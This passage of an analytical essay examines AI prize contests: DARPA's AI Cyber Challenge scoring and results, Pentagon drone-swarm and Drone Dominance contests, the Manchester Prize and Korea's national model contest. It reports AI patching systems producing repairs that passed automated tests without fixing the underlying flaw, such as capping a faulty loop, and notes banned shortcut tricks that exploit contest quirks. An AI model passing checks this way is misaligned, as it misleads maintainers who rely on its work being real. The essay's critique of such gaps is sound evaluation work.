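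The scored round lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models. Teams lost access to their systems when the round opened, so each system had to download the projects, search them for flaws, write repairs and submit them by itself. The systems could reach the internet only to query approved language models and to fetch what they needed to build the software. Three unscored practice rounds had let the teams and organisers look for faults in their own systems.

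Because the projects were public, the organisers could hide only the flaws and the choice of projects. They wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, because a language model might have memorised a published flaw and its repair. Eight of the 48 scored tasks had no planted flaw and tested whether a system could find real ones. All three projects that Zhang and colleagues class as health-care software were in this group, so ARPA-H's concern had little weight in the scoring.

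### How a system earned points

In 16 of the tasks, a system had to search a whole project for flaws, as a developer might before releasing a new version. In the other 32, it received a proposed change to the code and had to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists four ways a system could earn points.

| Submission | What it had to contain | Most it could earn |
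|---|---|---|
| Proof | An input that reliably makes the program crash because of the flaw | 2 points |
| Patch | A repair that removes the flaw and passes the project's functional tests | 6 points |
| Report check | A correct verdict on whether a flaw report sent by the organisers is true | 1 point |
| Bundle | A correct link between the proof, patch and report for one flaw | 7 points |

A patch earned three times as many points as a proof that a flaw existed, because a patch saves a software maintainer more work. A wrong link in a bundle could lose a team as many points as a correct one earned, since it could lead a maintainer to waste time on the wrong problem. A system could also submit a patch for a flaw it had not proved.

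The first three kinds of submission lost value over time. DARPA multiplied the points by

0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

so an immediate answer earned full points, one at the halfway mark earned 75%, and one at the deadline earned half. For a report check, the clock started when the organisers sent the report.

DARPA then added up the points for each task and multiplied the total by an accuracy factor:

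accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here *r* is the share of the system's submissions on that task that were accurate. The factor is 0.9999 at 90% accuracy, so the system loses almost nothing. It loses about 6% at 50% accuracy, 13% at 40%, and 41% at 20%.

Suppose a system proves that a flaw exists halfway through a task and earns 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points. It patches the flaw when a quarter of the time is left and earns 6 × 0.625 = 3.75 points, for a total of 5.25 before any bundle. If it submitted nothing else, it keeps all 5.25. If it also made eight wrong submissions, only two of its ten would be accurate, and its score would fall to 3.1.

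The scoring rules shaped what teams built. A second proof of the same flaw did not count against accuracy, although DARPA scored only the latest one, at its lower value. Teams therefore submitted each new proof as soon as they had it. Surplus patches lowered accuracy, so most teams were more careful with them. Four teams worked out the smallest set of patches that covered all their proofs. The three that wrote patches without a proof held them back until later in the task.

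Bundles accounted for about a quarter of all the points, but those points mostly rewarded systems a second time for finding and fixing the same flaw. A system that writes a patch in response to a proof already has the link between them that a bundle reports. Of 99 bundles submitted, 91 were correct, and in seven of the other eight the link was correct but the patch had failed.

DARPA also banned shortcuts that a formula could not catch. It forbade teams to compare a task's code with the public original to see what the organisers had changed, or to look for signs of the organisers' writing style. Either trick would have worked well in the contest but not outside it, where nobody has a clean copy to compare with. DARPA also banned repairs that hide a flaw by crippling the program. It admitted that its scoring might have loopholes and, as in the 2004 race, kept the right to add new rules.

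### A penalty worth $1.5 million

Carney's award ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, list each team's points by category. These points add up to the team's score before the accuracy penalty.

| Team | Accurate submissions | Before penalty | Penalty | Final score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 91% | 393.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 89% | 220.0 | 0.6 | 219.4 | $3 million |
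| Theori | 44% | 227.0 | 16.3 | 210.7 | $1.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54% | 167.2 | 13.5 | 153.7 | none |
| Shellphish | 95% | 136.0 | 0.1 | 135.9 | none |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 89% | 105.4 | 0.3 | 105.0 | none |
| Lacrosse | 43% | 10.7 | 1.1 | 9.6 | none |

Before the penalty, Theori, a security company with researchers in the United States and South Korea, had 7.0 more points for proofs, patches and report checks than Trail of Bits, a small New York security firm. After the penalty, Theori was 8.7 points behind. Trail of Bits therefore won $3 million for second place and Theori won $1.5 million for third; without the penalty, their places would have been reversed. Theori would have kept second place if it had cut its penalty by a little more than half.

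The argument for the penalty is that open-source maintainers have to read every submission. Fewer than a third of Theori's patches were accurate, so a volunteer who received them would have spent most of their time rejecting bad ones. The argument against penalizing Theori is that its errors came mostly in bursts on a few tasks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its system produced patches in parallel without removing duplicates, which an engineer might be able to fix quickly.

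I think the penalty was, if anything, too gentle. A system that is wrong half the time loses only 6% of its points, and few maintainers would keep reading its reports for long. The penalty decided second place because the scores were close, but it would not have changed any other team's position. DARPA had a reason to be lenient, since it wanted teams to try new techniques and a harsh penalty would have pushed them to submit only what they were sure of.

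### Reconciling the published results

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first announced a total of 70 planted flaws, which meant 77% were found and 61% patched. The organisers later recounted and revised the total to 63, raising the rates to 86% and 68%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) includes a correction, but the older total still appears elsewhere, including in an interview DARPA published with Kathleen Fisher, who led the office that ran the contest.

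The corrected announcement also mistakenly says that the teams patched 68% of "the vulnerabilities identified." They patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of all 63 but 80% of the 54 that their systems found.

Both rates are for the seven systems combined, so they overstate what someone running a single system could expect. DARPA compares them with the semifinal, where teams found 37% of 59 planted flaws and patched 25%. The improvement is real, but the quality of the entrants was not the only difference between the two events. The semifinal used five projects instead of more than twenty, and a team could get credit for a patch only if it had proved the flaw itself.

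Counts of the real, unplanted flaws also vary. DARPA announced 18 on the day of the awards, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues list 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. The counts probably differ because of timing, since DARPA's slides said more information would follow once the organisers had finished reporting the flaws to maintainers. Most of the 25 are crashes, exhausted memory or arithmetic errors. These are worth fixing, but the count does not show how many an attacker could have used.

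DARPA's most quoted figure, about $152 per successful task, is hard to reconcile with the competition's total spending and scores. Its slides put total spending by the seven teams at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. Even the slowest proof earned one point and the slowest patch three, so the scores represent at most about 700 successful submissions, at more than $500 each. The $152 must therefore either exclude cloud computers, which were most of the bill, or include many repeat submissions that scored nothing. Total spending comes to about $6,600 for each planted flaw that at least one system found, which is still cheap compared with a team of specialists working for weeks.

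### Why Team Atlanta won by so much

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gap came from reliability rather than better methods. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring through all seven phases of the final, while Trail of Bits gained little after the third phase and Theori after the fourth.

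Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic with 4.9 million lines of code, was a likely common cause of the failures. Building it for testing took about a terabyte of disk space, which could crash a system that did not manage its storage carefully. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug came second in points for proofs but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches. Team Atlanta had failures too, and its system silently did nothing on every task from one Java project. These diagnoses are partly guesswork, because the teams chose which logs to send and the organisers had designed the logging for live monitoring.

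To find out how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues tried standard methods on all 63 flaws. The usual automated way to look for flaws is fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. Ordinary fuzzing, with 16 processor cores for up to six hours per test program, found 34 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where programs tend to reject malformed inputs before they reach the flaw. To test patching, they gave each of two coding agents a proof of every flaw. A minimal agent taken from Team Atlanta's system correctly repaired 31, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, repaired 33.

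They conclude that a system that only applied these standard methods and kept running could have finished in the top three. The laboratory runs were easier than the contest in some ways, because each method worked alone and the patching agents did not have to find the flaws first. But the conclusion fits the contest results. Several teams missed flaws that ordinary fuzzing finds, because their systems had crashed or had discarded a valid proof that failed to repeat on the first try.

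With the help of language models, six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzing baseline missed. Most of these were in tasks that showed the system a recent change to the code, which narrowed the search. Others needed an input in a complicated format, which a model could work out by reading the code but fuzzing's random changes would almost never produce.

Whether the contest rewarded the right thing depends on what DARPA wanted from it. It was a noisy test of research ideas, since a clever method earned nothing if its scheduler ran out of memory, but a much better test of tools for maintainers. Real projects may also be enormous and awkward to build, and a tool that stops after two days is of limited use. DARPA's stated aims leaned towards producing practical tools, and included software that could move into real-world use and a new generation of security companies.

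### Patches that passed the tests and were wrong

In the same baseline experiment by Zhang and colleagues, two experts read each patch that had passed the automatic checks, which required it to compile, stop the known crash and pass the project's tests. They judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of the minimal agent's 57 (46%) to be wrong.

Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by capping how many times a faulty loop could run. Others blocked one way of reaching the flaw but left another open. One patch to an image library prevented the crash but produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures, which the library's tests did not check. A few introduced new mistakes.

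The contest entrants did better, with error rates of about 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits, probably because their systems tested each patch against several proofs or had a model criticise it before submission. The comparison is rough, since the entrants chose which patches to submit, while the baseline agents attempted all 63 flaws. The baseline also used models available in 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

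These error rates show a gap in the winning condition. DARPA tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams, which caught many incomplete repairs, and audited submissions after the round. But Zhang and colleagues list the correctness of a patch's behaviour among what the contest did not evaluate. The figure of 43 patched flaws is best read as the number for which some system produced a patch that met the rules. The sponsor of a larger contest could have experts read a random sample of patches and scale each team's score by the result. In the study, reading 110 patches took about two weeks of expert time, which would cost little compared with a $4 million prize.

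### From the contest to real software

DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software. With ARPA-H, it offered another $1.4 million to finalists that used these systems on real projects. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how they worked with maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that when this phase ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA had paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw.

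This second pot was a small inducement prize with a better winning condition than the final. It paid for real flaws in software that people use, so teams could not profit from the quirks of planted ones. However, 41% of the money went unspent. The reports do not explain why, but the $10,000 limit may have been too low to justify learning a large project and persuading its maintainers to accept a repair.

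Before their systems could do this work, the teams had to adapt them to conditions that differed from the contest's. The systems had to find real flaws instead of ones DARPA had written, produce reports people could read instead of data for a scoring program, and handle projects that did not come in DARPA's standard package with test programs attached. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system to examine the software inside medical devices, because manufacturers usually supply it as compiled code and the contest had used only source code.

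This is overfitting to prize conditions, but it is mild and mostly repairable. The teams made the changes within months, and the core abilities carried over. Cost was a harder problem. In the final, a system could spend hundreds of dollars on a single task and run on a large cloud cluster. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers with one computer, and the released code does not run easily on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest include a track with tight resource limits, which would make teams design for those users from the start.

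Operators of critical infrastructure, the group DARPA most wanted to help, have been the slowest to adopt the systems. DARPA introduced the finalists to utilities, hospitals and their suppliers, but by spring 2026 Theori had agreements with "fewer than five" such organisations, its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and some were interested but could not get permission. The most successful project so far, by Trail of Bits with the Department of Health and Human Services, has fixed many flaws in medical devices.

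A prize can do little about obstacles like these. DARPA could pay teams to build a system, but not a water company to let an outsider scan its control software. An advance market commitment would have come closer to solving the problem, because the buyer would have been part of the agreement from the start. The finalists did reach these operators indirectly, since equipment makers use many of the open-source components the teams have been repairing.

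### What general-purpose models can do now

The finalists built their systems around commercial language models, and about 94% of their spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Those models have improved a great deal since the final. In November 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and patching flaws that has stricter safeguards against misuse (Johnson 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks) yet built by Britain's AI Security Institute (Kovacs 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). Cheaper models have improved too, and in August researchers were reported to be increasingly worried about them (Johnson 2026, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten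 dramatically better at hacking*).

A cyber range tests whether a model can break into a network, whereas AIxCC tested whether a system could find and repair flaws in source code, so success on one does not translate directly into a score on the other. Still, much of what the finalists built around the models of 2025 compensated for those models' weaknesses, and Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems.

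This makes it hard to credit the contest with the rise of AI bug-hunting. The AI companies would have improved their models without it, and they have found customers for the results. The contest did produce open-source systems that anyone can run or modify, and several finalists argue that these are also cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a commercial model's output and learn little of value. Brunson has an interest in the comparison because his firm offers an alternative, and the finalists' own systems also use commercial models that are billed by usage.

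The contest's more lasting contribution may be its work on checking repairs. To score points, every finalist had to automatically build the software, reproduce the crash, apply a patch and test the result. Andrew Carney, who ran the contest for DARPA, said that a lot of the discussion with infrastructure organisations is about this ability. These organisations often have customised equipment on which they struggle to test a patch, if they can install one at all. As models find more flaws, the people who decide whether a repair is safe to install will have to do more of the work.

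## Voice-commanded drone swarms: the Pentagon's $100 million prize

In January 2026 three military bodies offered up to $100 million for software that lets one person direct a mixed group of drones, robot boats and ground vehicles by voice. This was the Pentagon's next large AI prize after DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and it came with far less published detail. DARPA had released the formula that decided its challenge, so outsiders could recalculate the ranking, but the announcement of the new prize gave no pass mark. By early December the Pentagon had not named a winner.

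The sponsors were the US Navy; the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology companies into military work; and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of Special Operations Command. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* describes DAWG as essentially a rebranding of Replicator, an earlier programme to buy thousands of small autonomous drones quickly. Replicator missed a delivery goal in August 2025.

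### What the software has to do

Most military drones need at least one trained operator each. DIU (2026) asked for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", a software layer that turns a commander's speech, typing or touch into instructions for vehicles from different manufacturers. Earlier Navy trials were much simpler. Defense One reports that one used about a dozen boats in basic manoeuvres and another relied on choreographed movements.

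Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance for entrants. An easy one is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal formation. A harder one tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for new orders unless a threat crosses a line called Bravo. For that order, the software has to turn the speech into text, find the line on its map, work out what counts as a threat, and divide the lookout duty among the vehicles. A mistake at any of these steps can pass unnoticed into the next. The order also leaves out what the vehicles should do if a threat crosses the line. The software can ask the operator, but the guidance warned that connections would be intermittent and that the system might eventually have to run without cloud access.

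### Sprints, money and follow-on contracts

Companies had 12 days to apply, until 25 January, and had to be ready to start testing within 10 days of learning they had been selected. The sponsors planned the contest as a series of "sprints" over six months. A company could join only before the first sprint and had to complete each one to enter the next.

The Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson reports in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* that the contest has five phases. The first covers only software, and later ones use real vehicles. The Pentagon's description of the later phases includes "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", which suggests that the finished software would manage an attack from take-off to strike.

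DIU expected to make several awards but did not say how much each sprint would pay. The prize was "up to" $100 million, so the sponsors could also spend less. Emil Michael, then DIU's acting director, promised immediate follow-on contracts to companies that performed. These contracts may well be worth more than the prize, as they were for Mayhem, the 2016 cyber contest winner. The sprint rules may therefore also determine who supplies the software to the armed forces.

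### What is public and what is not

| Part of the contest | In the announcements and press reports | Missing from them |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $100 million, several awards | Payment per sprint or per company |
| Progress | Complete one sprint to enter the next | Pass marks, number of trials, judges |
| Task | Spoken, typed or touch orders to mixed vehicles | Test scenarios and noise levels |
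| Lost connections | Operators must see the true state of communications | How testers measure this |
| Afterwards | Follow-on contracts | Their size and terms |

The most useful safety requirement in the public terms concerns lost connections. According to Breaking Defense, the guidance requires the software to show operators realistically whether they can reach their vehicles and what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, said in the announcement that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why.

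DIU's announcement does not say how either aim will be measured. It does not set a limit on misheard orders, penalize wrong actions, or require a person to approve an attack. AI Spectrum India, a trade site, paraphrases the terms as calling for "valid, logged, auditable commands", but that wording does not appear in the announcement. A log would help investigators trace a bad order, but it would not measure how often bad orders happen.

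The sponsors may test for all of this inside the sprints, but to judge the results, an outsider would need to know how many orders they tried. Suppose the software carries out 99% of spoken orders correctly and its mistakes are independent. It would have an 82% chance of completing a 20-order trial without a mistake (0.99²⁰), but a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 orders. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 orders in a row without a mistake. They could do that cheaply in the software phase, with recorded voices and battlefield noise, but probably not with live boats and aircraft.

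The sponsors could publish the measures, the number of trials and the permitted error rate while keeping the scenarios secret. Publishing the jamming conditions would help an enemy, and entrants could overfit to known scenarios. DARPA took a similar approach in the AI Cyber Challenge when it published the scoring formula and hid the flaws.

### Who entered, and who left

Most public information about the entrants comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Manson reports that the sponsors chose only a handful of companies, including SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI, which were expected to work on the entire project. Their owner, Elon Musk, signed a 2015 open letter warning about autonomous weapons and has argued for a ban on offensive weapons that select targets beyond meaningful human control.

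OpenAI played a smaller part, supporting a successful bid by Applied Intuition. The bid limits OpenAI's technology to turning commanders' voices and other instructions into digital commands, and excludes it from operating the swarm, integrating weapons or having targeting authority. An OpenAI spokesperson said two partner companies had included OpenAI's open-source technology in their bids.

Some defense officials wanted a similar boundary for the whole contest, telling Manson that generative AI should only translate and not control how drones behave. That boundary is hard to maintain because translating an order such as the one about Line Bravo means deciding what the commander meant. A wrong translation can send a drone to the wrong place even if the model doesn't control the drone directly.

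Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's submission succeeded, but that the company told the government on 11 February, after an internal ethics review, that it would not continue.

Anthropic had also applied while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). The company wanted guarantees that the military would not use the models for domestic surveillance or to control autonomous weapons without adequate human oversight, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. The Pentagon refused, saying it could use commercial AI in any way US law allows.

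The contest lost at least one capable entrant over ethics, and the sponsors had no published way to credit a company for the limits it set. But such limits did not always keep a company out, since Applied Intuition's bid succeeded with OpenAI's restrictions written into it.

### The last known stage

On 19 November 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, announced that it had "advanced" the Orchestrator programme. The statement, carried in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), says the evaluation focused on technologies that can scale up and work with any vehicle, and that the department will publish results when the challenge is complete. It names no finalists or payments. The contest was planned to last six months and began in early 2026, so it should have ended by late summer.

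The programme now sits under Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort led by Owen West, who also directs DIU. The project is setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had issued near-term deadlines for that work. In an October letter, they wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" and that they would measure success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a working solution (Newsroom America, *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

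### The Gauntlets, where rank decides the order

DIU also runs Drone Dominance, a larger contest that has made more of its rules and results public. The Pentagon plans to spend about $1 billion on it and to acquire more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, mostly attack drones that destroy themselves when they hit. Companies compete for orders instead of a cash prize, and their rank in a trial called a Gauntlet determines how many drones the Pentagon buys from each. This resembles an advance market commitment, except that no company knows how many drones it will sell until the rankings come out.

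The first Gauntlet, at Fort Benning in February and March 2026, led to orders for 11 companies. The second had three stages. In June, 49 companies flew 79 designs in Michigan with their own pilots, and 19 companies passed, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2*. AeroVironment and Kratos, two established manufacturers, were among the 30 that failed. The 19 then had about five weeks to deliver 120 drones of each type. In August, military personnel with a few days of training flew the drones against jamming in unscripted scenarios. This was a sensible guard against overfitting, since a drone that only its maker's best pilot could fly would have done badly.

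The operators flew 1,858 sorties (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*), and the Pentagon said it would buy about 60,000 drones. Neros, a Californian startup, came first in close-quarters fighting and third in long-range strikes. It received an order for 14,000 drones (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*). Perennial Autonomy, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, won the long-range category and an order for 8,000.

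DIU said that all 11 long-range designs in the second Gauntlet reached 15 kilometres, while only 24% of drones in the first had reached 10. The drones probably improved, but the comparison exaggerates the improvement. DIU counted designs in the second Gauntlet and individual drones in the first, so a design that failed repeatedly could still count as having reached 15 kilometres. The qualifying round had also removed the weaker companies.

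### The rule on Chinese parts

US law bars the military from buying drones with certain Chinese components, and the second Gauntlet extended the ban to batteries and motors. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* describes delivery of the 120 drones as a pass-or-fail test, with disqualification for a late or incomplete order.

The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family Win* reports that in August most of the startups competing for $300 million in contracts failed to produce drones free of Chinese-made components or materials. Yet Harper lists the same 19 companies as flying at the second Gauntlet that had qualified in June. Either the companies replaced the parts in a few weeks or the Pentagon relaxed the rule, and Harper's account of the results does not mention the problem. Disqualifying every company that failed would have removed most of the field before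 a soldier flew anything, and the final ranking would have depended as much on the companies' suppliers as on their drones.

The first Gauntlet gives firmer evidence that this kind of rule can outweigh performance. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that by 25 August, more than five months after that trial, the winners had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's public tracker, and only three of the 11 companies had finished. Roblin thinks the likely cause was a shortage of permitted motors, batteries, chips and sensors.

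Skycutter, a British company, had the highest score in the first trial. Its representative told Axios that it had redesigned its drone with a Ukrainian partner to remove Chinese parts (*U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*, 2026). But the tracker still listed every drone Skycutter had delivered as "pending inspection", which could reflect a problem with components or slow paperwork. Neros, which came second, delivered all 2,400 of its drones by early July and earned a bonus order for 2,000 more. This brought its total orders to 4,400 drones, more than the largest initial order of 3,000.

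Roblin writes that officials knew about the shortage and designed the orders to push manufacturers into making more parts. Companies spent money to satisfy the rule because they could lose the whole contract if they failed. The Pentagon could write a safeguard the same way, for example by disqualifying any system that attacks the wrong target more often than a fixed limit allows.

### Speed, newcomers and unmeasured safeguards

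Supporters of military prizes point first to speed. The Pentagon asked industry for information in November 2025, chose 25 companies in January and had them flying in late February. Travis Metz, who leads Drone Dominance, said this pace felt "insanely slow" to entrepreneurs and "recklessly fast" by Pentagon standards, according to Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*.

The contests also bring in new suppliers. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that small and medium-sized firms competed in the first round, while Lockheed and Anduril were absent. Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who helps run the testing, contrasted this with the older practice of holding one competition and then awarding a sole-source contract for a decade. Holding a new round about every six months also lets the Pentagon correct a bad rule or a bad choice of supplier much sooner.

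The objection to these contests is that they reward capability without measuring safeguards. Burkardt said the programme was happy to get "the 60 percent solution" and work out the rest later. That may be reasonable for a cheap drone steered by a person, but the missing 40% matters more in software that interprets spoken orders to attack. Burkardt's team listed three extra abilities that could give a company an advantage in the second Gauntlet: automatic target recognition, autonomous tasks such as searching an area, and control of several drones by one operator. None concerns preventing strikes on the wrong target or letting an operator call off an attack.

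Measuring errors during the sprints would add little cost, because the companies and operators are already running the trials. Defenders can argue that a contest is only the first check, since the 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But that testing may come after a contest has chosen the supplier, when the pressure to field the system is greatest.

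## Prizes decided by panels: Britain's Manchester Prize and South Korea's national model contest

The Drone Dominance organisers could rank companies by flying their drones. Other sponsors want a result that no single test can measure, so they ask a panel to choose the winner. Britain's science ministry does this in the Manchester Prize, which rewards AI built for the public good. South Korea's science ministry uses both panels and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions for AI models, to decide which companies should build a national model. The Korean contest has caused more public argument, which has brought to light scores that show how a panel can change a result.

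### The Manchester Prize

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched the Manchester Prize in December 2023 and promised £1 million a year for a decade. Challenge Works runs it. In each round, judges pick up to ten finalists from written entries. Each finalist receives £100,000 and free computing to build a prototype, and one later wins £1 million. With ten finalists, the cash splits evenly between push funding for the finalists and pull funding for the winner. In the second round, the computing was worth up to £60,000 per finalist, according to the handbook for entrants, Manchester Prize (2024). Finalists keep their intellectual property and give up no shares.

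The first round of the Manchester Prize covered energy, environment and infrastructure. Its *Innovator Handbook* (2023) suggested ideas ranging from scheduling pothole repairs to predicting floods. Nearly 300 teams entered. Polaron, a company from Imperial College London whose software predicts a material's performance from microscope images of its structure, won in March 2025, according to the UK government's *British start-up wins £1 million AI prize for breakthrough slashing materials development*.

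For the second round, DSIT narrowed the theme to clean energy, and 118 teams applied, according to Challenge Works' *10 AI-powered solutions announced for the Manchester Prize* (2025). BiofuelAi, a University of Surrey company, won in June 2026. Its software models the process inside a biogas plant, where microbes break down farm and food waste, and recommends what the operator should feed the plant.

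DSIT has not kept to one award a year. It planned to name the second winner in March 2026 and did so three months late. The UK government's *Manchester Prize* (2024) page, last updated on 10 July 2026, lists only two rounds.

### Judging without a common test

The Manchester Prize judges use five criteria: innovation, impact, feasibility, long-term viability, and safety and ethics. DSIT added environmental sustainability to the safety and ethics criterion in the second round. Each criterion counts for 20% in the choice of finalists. The first handbook also weighted the criteria equally for the grand prize, but the second gives weights only for the finalist stage. Expert assessors score the entries, an independent panel makes recommendations, and DSIT decides who advances.

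A panel can roughly compare projects that no benchmark could rank, such as a pothole scheduler and a program that predicts the strength of an alloy, by asking how much each would matter and whether its team could deliver it. It can also give credit for a plan to find customers. DARPA's cyber contest did not score such plans, and finding customers turned out to be the finalists' main difficulty afterwards. However, outsiders cannot recalculate a panel's ranking, and applicants who fail to reach the final receive no individual feedback.

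To compete for the second grand prize, a finalist had to demonstrate a working prototype in near-real conditions and pass technical checks of its AI. It also had to provide its own forecast of the greenhouse gas emissions it would save by 2030 and in the longer term.

According to the University of Surrey's *Surrey spinout BiofuelAi wins flagship Manchester Prize with smarter green gas production* (2026), BiofuelAi's pilot trials raised revenue by 6 to 10% per site and cut carbon emissions by 28%. The announcement does not give the number of pilot sites or the baseline for the savings. The company forecasts that it could save 293,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2030. It was adding three new sites when it won, so most of that forecast depends on sales it has yet to make. DSIT could have held back part of the £1 million until independent engineers had measured a year of savings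 at those sites.

The safety criterion has a similar weakness, because teams earn credit for showing that they follow good practice and do not have to reach a measured standard. An entry with a weak safety score could also still win. If the judges simply average the five scores, an entry with 95 out of 100 on the other four criteria and 25 on safety averages 81, which beats an entry with 80 on everything. A minimum score for safety would prevent this. The first handbook also encouraged work on interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, but offered no separate points for it.

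### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea launched its project in June 2025 to reduce its dependence on foreign AI. It aimed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) cut 15 applicants to five after reviewing written proposals and presentations, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. Four of the five belonged to established technology, telecoms or gaming groups, and the fifth, Upstage, was a start-up.

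The ministry planned to drop one team at each evaluation until two remained. Teams still in the contest receive data, advanced chips for training and the title "K-AI company".

South Korea's contest held its first evaluation in January 2026 and gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert opinion and 25 for user opinion. The ten experts came from industry, universities and research institutes, and they read the teams' technical reports and training logs. A separate group of 49 people who work with AI, including start-up founders, tried out websites built on each model. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, and received a perfect 25 from the users, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

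### The "from scratch" rule

The ministry also required teams to build their own models. Its guidance defined a national model as one whose makers carry out everything from design to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. A foreign model that a Korean company had only adjusted would not qualify, however well it performed, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. Teams could use open-source tools, but they had to train the whole model themselves. They also had to credit open-source work and obey its licence terms, and no outside licence could restrict the model's use.

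Naver Cloud, part of the company behind South Korea's largest web portal, broke this rule with one component of its model, the vision encoder, which turns pictures into numbers that the language model can process. The encoder came from Qwen, a family of open models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Companies often borrow an encoder's design, but Naver also took the weights, the numbers a model learns during training, and kept them frozen, meaning it did not train them further.

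Naver passed the benchmark stage, but the ministry eliminated it for lack of originality. The second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said that a team starting from an open model had to reset the weights and rebuild them with its own data. In the same round, the ministry eliminated NC AI, the AI arm of a video game company, for missing the benchmark threshold. It had planned to eliminate only one team.

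The transcript of Ryu's briefing in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026) shows how officials reached the decision. Naver had stated in its technical report that it used the existing weights, and many of the experts marked this as a technical limitation. Naver later explained that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the ministry disregarded this because the evaluation was over. Critics had also accused Upstage and SK Telecom of failing to credit other people's work properly. The experts judged this an ethical shortcoming too minor to disqualify either team.

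Korean academics disagreed about whether the rule made sense. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University told Digital Today that a national model must carry no risk of technological dependence and that Naver's elimination was predictable. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University argued that a country with the right to modify and run a model independently need not insist on training it from scratch.

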